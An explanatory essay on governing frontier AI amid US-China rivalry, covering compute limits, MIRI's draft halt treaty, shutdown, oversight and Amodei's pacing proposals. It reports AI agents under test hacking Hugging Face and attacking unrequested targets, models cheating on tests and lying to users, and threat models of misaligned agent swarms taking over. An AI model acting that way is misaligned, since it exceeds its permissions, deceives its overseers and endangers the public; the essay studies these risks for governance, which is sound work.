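# Governing advanced AI under geopolitical competition: oversight, containment and shutdown

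## What is to be governed, and who is competing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies, most in the United States and some in China, build these models, and both governments see national interests at stake in them. Governing advanced AI means settling who may inspect the developers and give them orders, how to keep their systems within known bounds, and whether anyone can stop the work, or a system already running, while rivals continue. On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, called within hours of each other for limits on their own industry, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’* (2026).

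### From chips to running copies

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips. These chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can count them more easily than any other part of the process. An authority could register chips as they leave the factory, license exports and send inspectors into data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would allow clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) only in monitored facilities.

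Developers use the hardware to train a model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, an automated process uses a large body of data to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Further training then improves particular skills, especially coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Engineers cannot identify a model's aims by reading its weights, so inspectors have to test the model to learn what it will do.

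Before a training run, an authority can measure how much arithmetic it will take, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a thousand of them would reach the upper limit in about a month. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. A fixed limit also becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls to a third each year, so a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²³ in two years. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, which means monitoring thousands or tens of thousands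 of people, by their count, as well as machines.

The product of all this is a file of weights. Whoever copies the file can run the model, and a company that publishes it (an open-weight release) cannot take it back. Regulators could set security standards for storage, inspect for compliance and forbid publication, but only before a copy gets out. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A competitor can also get some of the model's value without the file through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. To limit distillation, an authority could also police who may send requests to a model and how many.

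Before a model is released, a regulator could demand a risk assessment, have outside experts check whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and refuse permission to sell it. Testing only just before release leaves a gap, because the developer may already be using the model internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to also require assessments before each new training run and before internal use. A release can also be partial. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its November flagship with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its verification.

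Customers of a closed model never hold its weights. They send requests over the internet to many copies running in data centres. The operator can therefore keep logs, refuse a customer or switch the copies off, and a government can order it to do so. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Such orders become more disruptive as people come to depend on the systems. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that weekly requests per active business user to its frontier models grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November. Scher and colleagues prefer to intervene before training for a further reason: once a dangerous model exists, an authority has to control every place where it might run.

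### What "shutdown" can mean

People use "shutdown" for three different acts. The first is stopping a running system, which falls to the data centre's operator. The weights stay on disk, so the operator can restart it the next day.

Another is stopping a single developer's training run, which that company or its government can decide to do. OpenAI chose to do this in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it continues smaller research runs and keeps selling its existing models.

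Stopping the whole field, usually called a halt, is a much larger undertaking and requires states to agree and to police one another, possibly for decades. Even the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would leave today's models in use. Arguments about one of these acts apply poorly to the others. For example, a company can cut the power to its own servers whether or not governments could hold a treaty together.

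Oversight is the power of someone other than the developer to inspect, test, audit and give orders about an AI system. It can extend to embedding outside experts in a company to evaluate its systems with the same access as an employee. Containment means keeping a system, its weights and the means of building it within known bounds. Shutdown depends on both, because an operator can only switch off the copies it can find, and a stolen or published model may be running on hardware that inspectors don't know about.

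### Companies against companies, states against states

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to the Hindi-language outlet Amar Ujala in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). When competitors are this close, a company that delays out of caution loses ground. Anthropic's Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says the company's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers keep comparable standards. Both companies have an interest in saying this, since a disadvantage that one firm bears alone is a good argument for binding its competitors, but the pace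 of releases supports their account.

The main competitors among states are the United States and China, and they may be pursuing different goals. Before President Trump's 2026 state visit to China, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that many in Washington see the competition as winner-take-all. On this view, whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that a human can, would own a machine that improves itself, and would pull ahead of everyone else. Chinese companies, by contrast, follow a state-sanctioned strategy of using AI in factories, robots and services.

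Former American officials disagree about whether Beijing chose this course or had no alternative. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, thinks Chinese leaders really are less interested in AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department in the same years, doubts it and points to heads of Chinese laboratories who complain that they lack computing power. China would give up little by accepting a limit if its leaders have little interest in AGI, but if it only lacks chips, it could use an American slowdown to catch up.

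Competition between companies and competition between states each limit what can be done about the other. A company that wants to slow down needs its competitors to slow down too, and only a government can make them. The government hesitates because foreign developers are outside its laws and would keep going. It also depends on private firms for its lead, and cannot easily restrain them in public while urging them to compete against a rival state. Domestic competition would in turn limit a treaty, since a state can promise only what it can make its own companies do.

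In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes acting on both layers at once, with a law that slows every American developer and export controls that keep advanced chips from China. He also defends staying at the front, saying that a leading company can lead others to adopt safer practices, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz makes that effect his main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that a company that races to set an example gives the others a reason to race.

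### The harms, and how likely experts think them

Four kinds of harm motivate the proposals. People may misuse AI to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An AI system may act outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, which at worst would leave humanity permanently disempowered or extinct. New capabilities may upset deterrence between states and tempt one of them to strike first. A government or a few executives who control the strongest systems may gain power that nobody else can check.

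Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that they do not all refer to the same event. The best-known survey figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published researchers in October 2023. The 1,321 who answered one question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

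That 5% drew criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions had produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. This shows that the wording did not create the number, but not that AI researchers are good at forecasting extinction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and existential threat was not a leading answer. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something nearer and more likely.

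Newer surveys also cover smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave 70%, and the general public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' median was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Forecasters attributed the difference to having less time to adapt. But in the rapid scenario AI also matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the added risk comes from speed and how much from capability. A slowdown that only postponed the same systems might therefore reduce the risk by less than the two figures suggest.

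A separate panel of 272 experts was more pessimistic, though much of the apparent gap comes from its threshold for catastrophe, since a loss of $100 billion was enough to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the panel judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations, including cyberattacks and weapons, and the centralisation of power. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their own $100 billion event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all, and their forecasts imply an overall chance of roughly 15% by that date. The panel of 272 is still more pessimistic because it put over 10% on each of 18 risks separately.

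### Capability at the start of December 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the independent Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Days later, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about a twentieth of the cost.

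The finding most relevant to governance concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build more capable successors without human involvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent months examining Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that perhaps 80% of the acceleration could come from using AI in research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

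Models do less well on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that models handle far shorter tasks in daily work than benchmarks suggest.

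Still, the level he describes is rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working unaided, had a 35% success rate in October on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. People remain central to the research, but their tools improve within months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

Six positions compete over what to do:

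- Advocates of an international halt want states to stop the development of more capable systems everywhere until researchers know how to make superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, safe.
- Advocates of pacing want the law to slow frontier development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.
- Supporters of supervision without a cap want governments to test, audit and correct developers but to set no ceiling on capability.
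- Those who would keep the lead think the United States is safest if it stays ahead of China and denies it advanced chips.
- Proponents of deterrence expect states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.
- Supporters of limited cooperation want rivals to go on competing while they agree on narrow shared dangers, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

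## The case for an international halt

Advocates of a halt argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. Engineers can't train a chosen goal into a model, or tell from its weights what goal it has acquired instead. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier tasks. Users still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tests and lie to users. A company can correct such faults in a weak model after they appear, but it would have no second chance with a system strong enough to disempower humanity.

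Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, shares much of this diagnosis. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, and he doesn't think anyone can yet count on the available fixes. If developers built AI as fast and easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even. Yet he concludes only that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the means to brake when it matters most. Those who want a full halt need a further argument about where the danger begins.

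Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see where it is. Developers can't predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so nobody can know which training run will be the last safe one. Scher concludes that the driver should brake soon, well before the edge.

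A country that halted AI development alone would gain little time. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries continued, they might gain a couple of years. This is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement with global enforcement and not just an American law.

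Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, because the nuclear industry and other fields guard against far smaller risks. The median estimate in the large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, although 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The argument would be almost as strong at 5%. A more serious difficulty is that a halt has dangers of its own, including war over its enforcement. Scher and colleagues judge that racing is worse, but the comparison with nuclear safety doesn't settle which danger is larger.

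### Who wants a halt, and of what

The best-known advocates of a halt are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. In October 2026 Soares put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, and he wants researchers to do specialised work instead, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

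Others call for a halt only to superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign group ControlAI calls for a ban on developing it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

A much broader group made the same demand in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. They want a prohibition that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call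 for a prohibition*. The institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in its October 2025 newsletter.

Someone can sign the Statement without supporting MIRI's proposal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads it as ruling out actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He expects a reasonable version of such a ban to have little near-term effect on AI development, whereas MIRI's draft would stop frontier training immediately. Because the Statement specifies a result to avoid, somebody would have to judge how close a project had come to it, and the fog argument implies that nobody can. MIRI therefore wants to ban the inputs to superintelligence. Under its draft, any unauthorised training run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

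### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues published the fifteen-article draft in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. They describe many of its numbers as best guesses.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powers might join later. The Council could act only by consensus. Below it, a technical body would track chips, oversee training and update the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other members of the agreement could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can respond quickly. Taiwan,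 which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections through a side arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The main restrictions are on training. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a pause. It could also exempt safe projects such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the upper limit.

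| Training run | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | 16 H100 chips get there in about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by both powers, monitoring | 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach the top |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exemptions | DeepSeek-V3 used 3 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | Applies to models trained before the agreement |

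By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models worldwide had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The prohibition would therefore start at less than a tenth of GPT-4's training computation. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly as a buffer against better algorithms. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep selling them, but the separate limit on further training would leave little room to improve them.

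The hardware rule supports the limits on training. Members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored site. An earlier version, which Scher presented in August 2025, set the threshold at eight. Sixteen is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still run permitted models on them. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into shared facilities, where their owners would use them remotely. Chip factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track the output, and the Council could cap annual production.

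The draft would also restrict research, to prevent anyone from finding a way around the limits on training. The restrictions would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run over scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but members would have to ban the rest, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person discovered it. They say they dislike restricting research but see no other way. Scher calls checking compliance with this ban one of the plan's weak points.

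### Refusal, cheating and withdrawal

A halt has to constrain countries that never agree to it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes doing this mainly by denying them chips. Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders, and they could also refuse to import outsiders' AI services. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all AI processors. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, the team argues, no outsider could build a competitive supply chain, and existing stocks would wear out. States that joined would get access to supervised computing and help with costs. The team also wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move to a country outside the agreement to continue banned work.

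Article XII covers anyone who defies the halt. Except in emergencies, states would start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware in a military strike. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical, take no territory and stop once the threat was over. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They state the threat explicitly because they think it deters better if everyone knows the consequences.

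This mechanism is weakest between the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Either could block a short-notice inspection of itself or a formal finding that it had broken the rules, because each of these steps requires the consent of the whole Council. The other would then have to tolerate the suspected project or attack a nuclear power and rely on a promise of restraint from a government it had just accused of cheating. A state outside the agreement would not have made that promise.

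A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. For governments that want stronger guarantees, Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

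Nuclear history only partly supports the draft. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept some states from building nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining, and North Korea withdrew and built them despite severe sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these failures and hold that a superintelligence must not appear even once, a standard that the treaty they take as a model would have failed four times. Their best answer is that advanced chips come from few suppliers, which gives a coalition more leverage than sanctions alone, as long as dangerous training still requires large numbers of those chips.

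### The route and the price

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. Appendix C of the draft describes a six-stage path, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin by jointly declaring that neither will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips. The two countries would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year and give notice of major training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and, eventually, its controlled development.

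This gradual approach makes the proposal more realistic but conflicts with its urgency, because frontier training would continue through the first two stages and probably into the third. If training could cross a dangerous threshold at any point, these stages would carry some of the risk that the treaty is meant to remove. Even if the later stages never followed, a register of chips and a working channel between officials would help with weaker agreements.

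The full agreement would have major drawbacks, many of which Scher and colleagues list. The world would forgo useful capabilities, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. The United States would give up its technological lead. The system for tracking chips and researchers could also serve an authoritarian government, though they think the present course carries more of that risk. In his 2025 talk, Scher compared AI with the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol. He put the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion and guessed that the AI industry was roughly thirty times larger, so a halt would meet stronger commercial resistance.

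He also sees one advantage of a halt over nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons give their owner an edge over rivals, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little to gain from cheating, but one that expected to control its own system would see a decisive advantage in reaching superintelligence while others kept to the treaty. The agreement's stability thus depends on whether leaders accept MIRI's view of alignment, not merely on whether they think AI is dangerous.

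### Four objections

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until the danger is clearer before halting development, because no test reliably shows when a model is about to become dangerous. They add that delay makes a halt harder to enforce, because more chips spread around the world and states may build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model exists, banning training is no longer enough.

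This last point is the strongest part of the reply, but it now counts against the draft. The draft's rules leave existing models in use on the assumption, stated for August 2025, that these models couldn't do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. METR has since found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because researchers there use AI. Existing models could therefore help with banned research if a treaty stopped only new training. By Scher and colleagues' own reasoning, the treaty would now need to control the use of the strongest models, and they expected such controls to be more invasive.

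Others accept a pause but want a short one. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. But they want an agreement that can last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and leaders can end a long halt early more easily than they can extend a short one that has run out. This is a sound way to handle uncertainty, provided that waiting has few downsides. But a long halt also gives cheats more time, and they foresee that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues also want time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. Including these aims widens support for a halt but makes it harder to define when the halt should end.

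Some AI companies hope to have AI do the alignment research, in which case a brief pause at the right moment might be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that the first systems able to do such research may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Developers would also need systems that either share their aims or do useful work under close control despite not sharing them, and Scher and colleagues find each "prima facie unlikely". They only outline this argument, and it rests on a judgement that many alignment researchers dispute. In 2026, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, which gives the argument some support because alignment research needs the same kind of judgement as designing evaluations. But that result covers only current models and doesn't show that somewhat better ones would fail.

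The remaining objection is that societies usually adapt to dangerous technology by building defences. Scher and colleagues answer that attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defence, as may be true of biological weapons. Even where defenders would win in the end, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before anyone has hardened the systems they target. This argument about timing is persuasive, and it is a reason to slow down whatever one thinks about superintelligence, but it doesn't by itself justify stopping for decades. To justify that, they rely on the stronger claim that superintelligence would almost certainly produce at least one weapon that nobody could defend against in time. Their candidates, nanotechnology and new forms of psychological manipulation, are guesses about technologies that don't yet exist. Governments would need better defences even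 with a halt, because current models would remain in circulation.

### Political will after the events of 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, and in their July 2026 version they still say that the political will does not exist. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, says the same is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't". It says that a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or policymakers who understand the danger could change the situation quickly.

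In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* reports that within weeks more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies had signed a statement. They asked the US government to work with other states on tools that could slow AI development if necessary, which is considerably less than a halt.

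Public support is harder to judge. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes stalling development, cites a September poll in which most respondents, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. It doesn't name the pollster, and people who want companies to stop building superintelligence do not necessarily accept export bans, limits on research or air strikes. Some politicians have taken up the demand. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. World leaders at the United Nations called in September for reining in the race. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical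 solutions.

The draft treaty needs the American president's support more than that of any of these people, but Donald Trump moved further from supporting a halt. In mid-September he declared that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that whoever wins at AI wins. The summer's alarm led to a White House accord in which developers agreed to admit outside evaluators, and it persuaded industry leaders to support a slower pace. Neither step prevents companies from training more capable models. If a halt comes only after a worse incident, the models that cause it will already exist when negotiations begin. MIRI designed its treaty to start before such models exist.

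## The case for slowing the frontier by law

Advocates of pacing share many of the fears behind calls for a halt. Unlike MIRI, they believe that developers can learn to build powerful AI safely by studying existing models, if given enough time. They want a law to provide that time, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

The idea spread upwards from the companies' own staff. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter with more than 1,300 signatures, they asked only for the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress identify three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good way to address the danger. They consider much of this uncertain,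 but still want the government to prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

Two developments persuaded Dario Amodei to call for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

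Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when an open letter first proposed a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or mount an attack, and researchers could have learned little about such behaviour from them. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and researchers can study how. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. This assumes that lessons from today's models will still hold for much stronger ones, which MIRI's researchers doubt. Much of the disagreement between supporters of pacing and supporters of a halt is about this assumption.

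The September essay proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, then developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The second step also needed government help, because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves. In the essay's second part, on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation.

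### Five principles for a law

Amodei published an early outline, not a bill. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the proposed law would apply only to frontier companies and be based on five principles.

The first is the requirement that companies assess risks before training and internal use. The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and companies would also have to report serious incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz supports this but doubts that lawmakers can specify a report that companies couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, California's AI safety law, but follows a separate policy in practice.

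The second principle is mandatory testing. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. The major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, so the power to block would be a larger change than the testing.

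The third principle is embedded evaluators, who would monitor what a company does between tests. Amodei compares them with the supervisors bank regulators place inside banks, and in September he called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted the idea voluntarily, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property. A law would have to specify what information companies may withhold from evaluators.

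The fourth principle is a speed limit on self-improvement. The fifth covers the pace of capabilities in general, for which Amodei considers two methods. A law could cap the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable, or it could block the training or deployment of models that pass set capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He prefers thresholds. Unlike a cap on computing, they wouldn't loosen as algorithms improve, but they require someone to measure capability reliably.

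Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency, such as the US government's CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic on testing. He proposes no thresholds himself, so the fifth principle could impose a near halt or have almost no effect, depending on where the agency set them.

Amodei also wants the federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. He would combine the rules with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. He argues that the rules should be compulsory because a single company that ignored voluntary standards could endanger the public, which is why the law already binds airlines and drug makers.

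### How much time a waiting period would buy

Anthropic and its competitors already use AI to help write code and run experiments. Amodei wants to allow this but prevent full recursive self-improvement. He says AI can't yet build its successors without people but could become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

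Amodei proposes a law that would keep any model much more capable than its predecessors out of research on its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has set itself a shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. Both versions let the company use the new model for safety work during the wait. Under Anthropic's rule, this work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait slows the loop in which AI improves AI and gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

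A simplified calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a company needs 150 days to build its next model with the help of its current one, about the time between Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Suppose also that every generation takes the same amount of work and that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last. Without a wait, the first five generations would take 150, 100, 67, 44 and 30 days, or 391 days in total.

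The effect of a waiting period depends on what researchers do during it. They might stop work on the successor entirely, or continue it using the newest model whose waiting period is already over.

| Wait after each new model | Days to build five generations if research continues with older models | Days if research stops during each wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 391 | 391 |
| 14 days | 409 | 447 |
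| 60 days | 466 | 631 |
| 90 days | 496 | 751 |

Amodei's proposal restricts the new model, not the researchers, so the middle column is closer to it. In that column, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 75 to 105 days to a period of more than a year, and Anthropic's 14 days would add less than three weeks. A wait adds more time when each model speeds up research more. If each one doubled the pace, the five generations would take 291 days without a wait, and a 60-day wait would add about 100. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the speed-up from one generation to the next, so these totals illustrate how the rule works and don't predict its effect.

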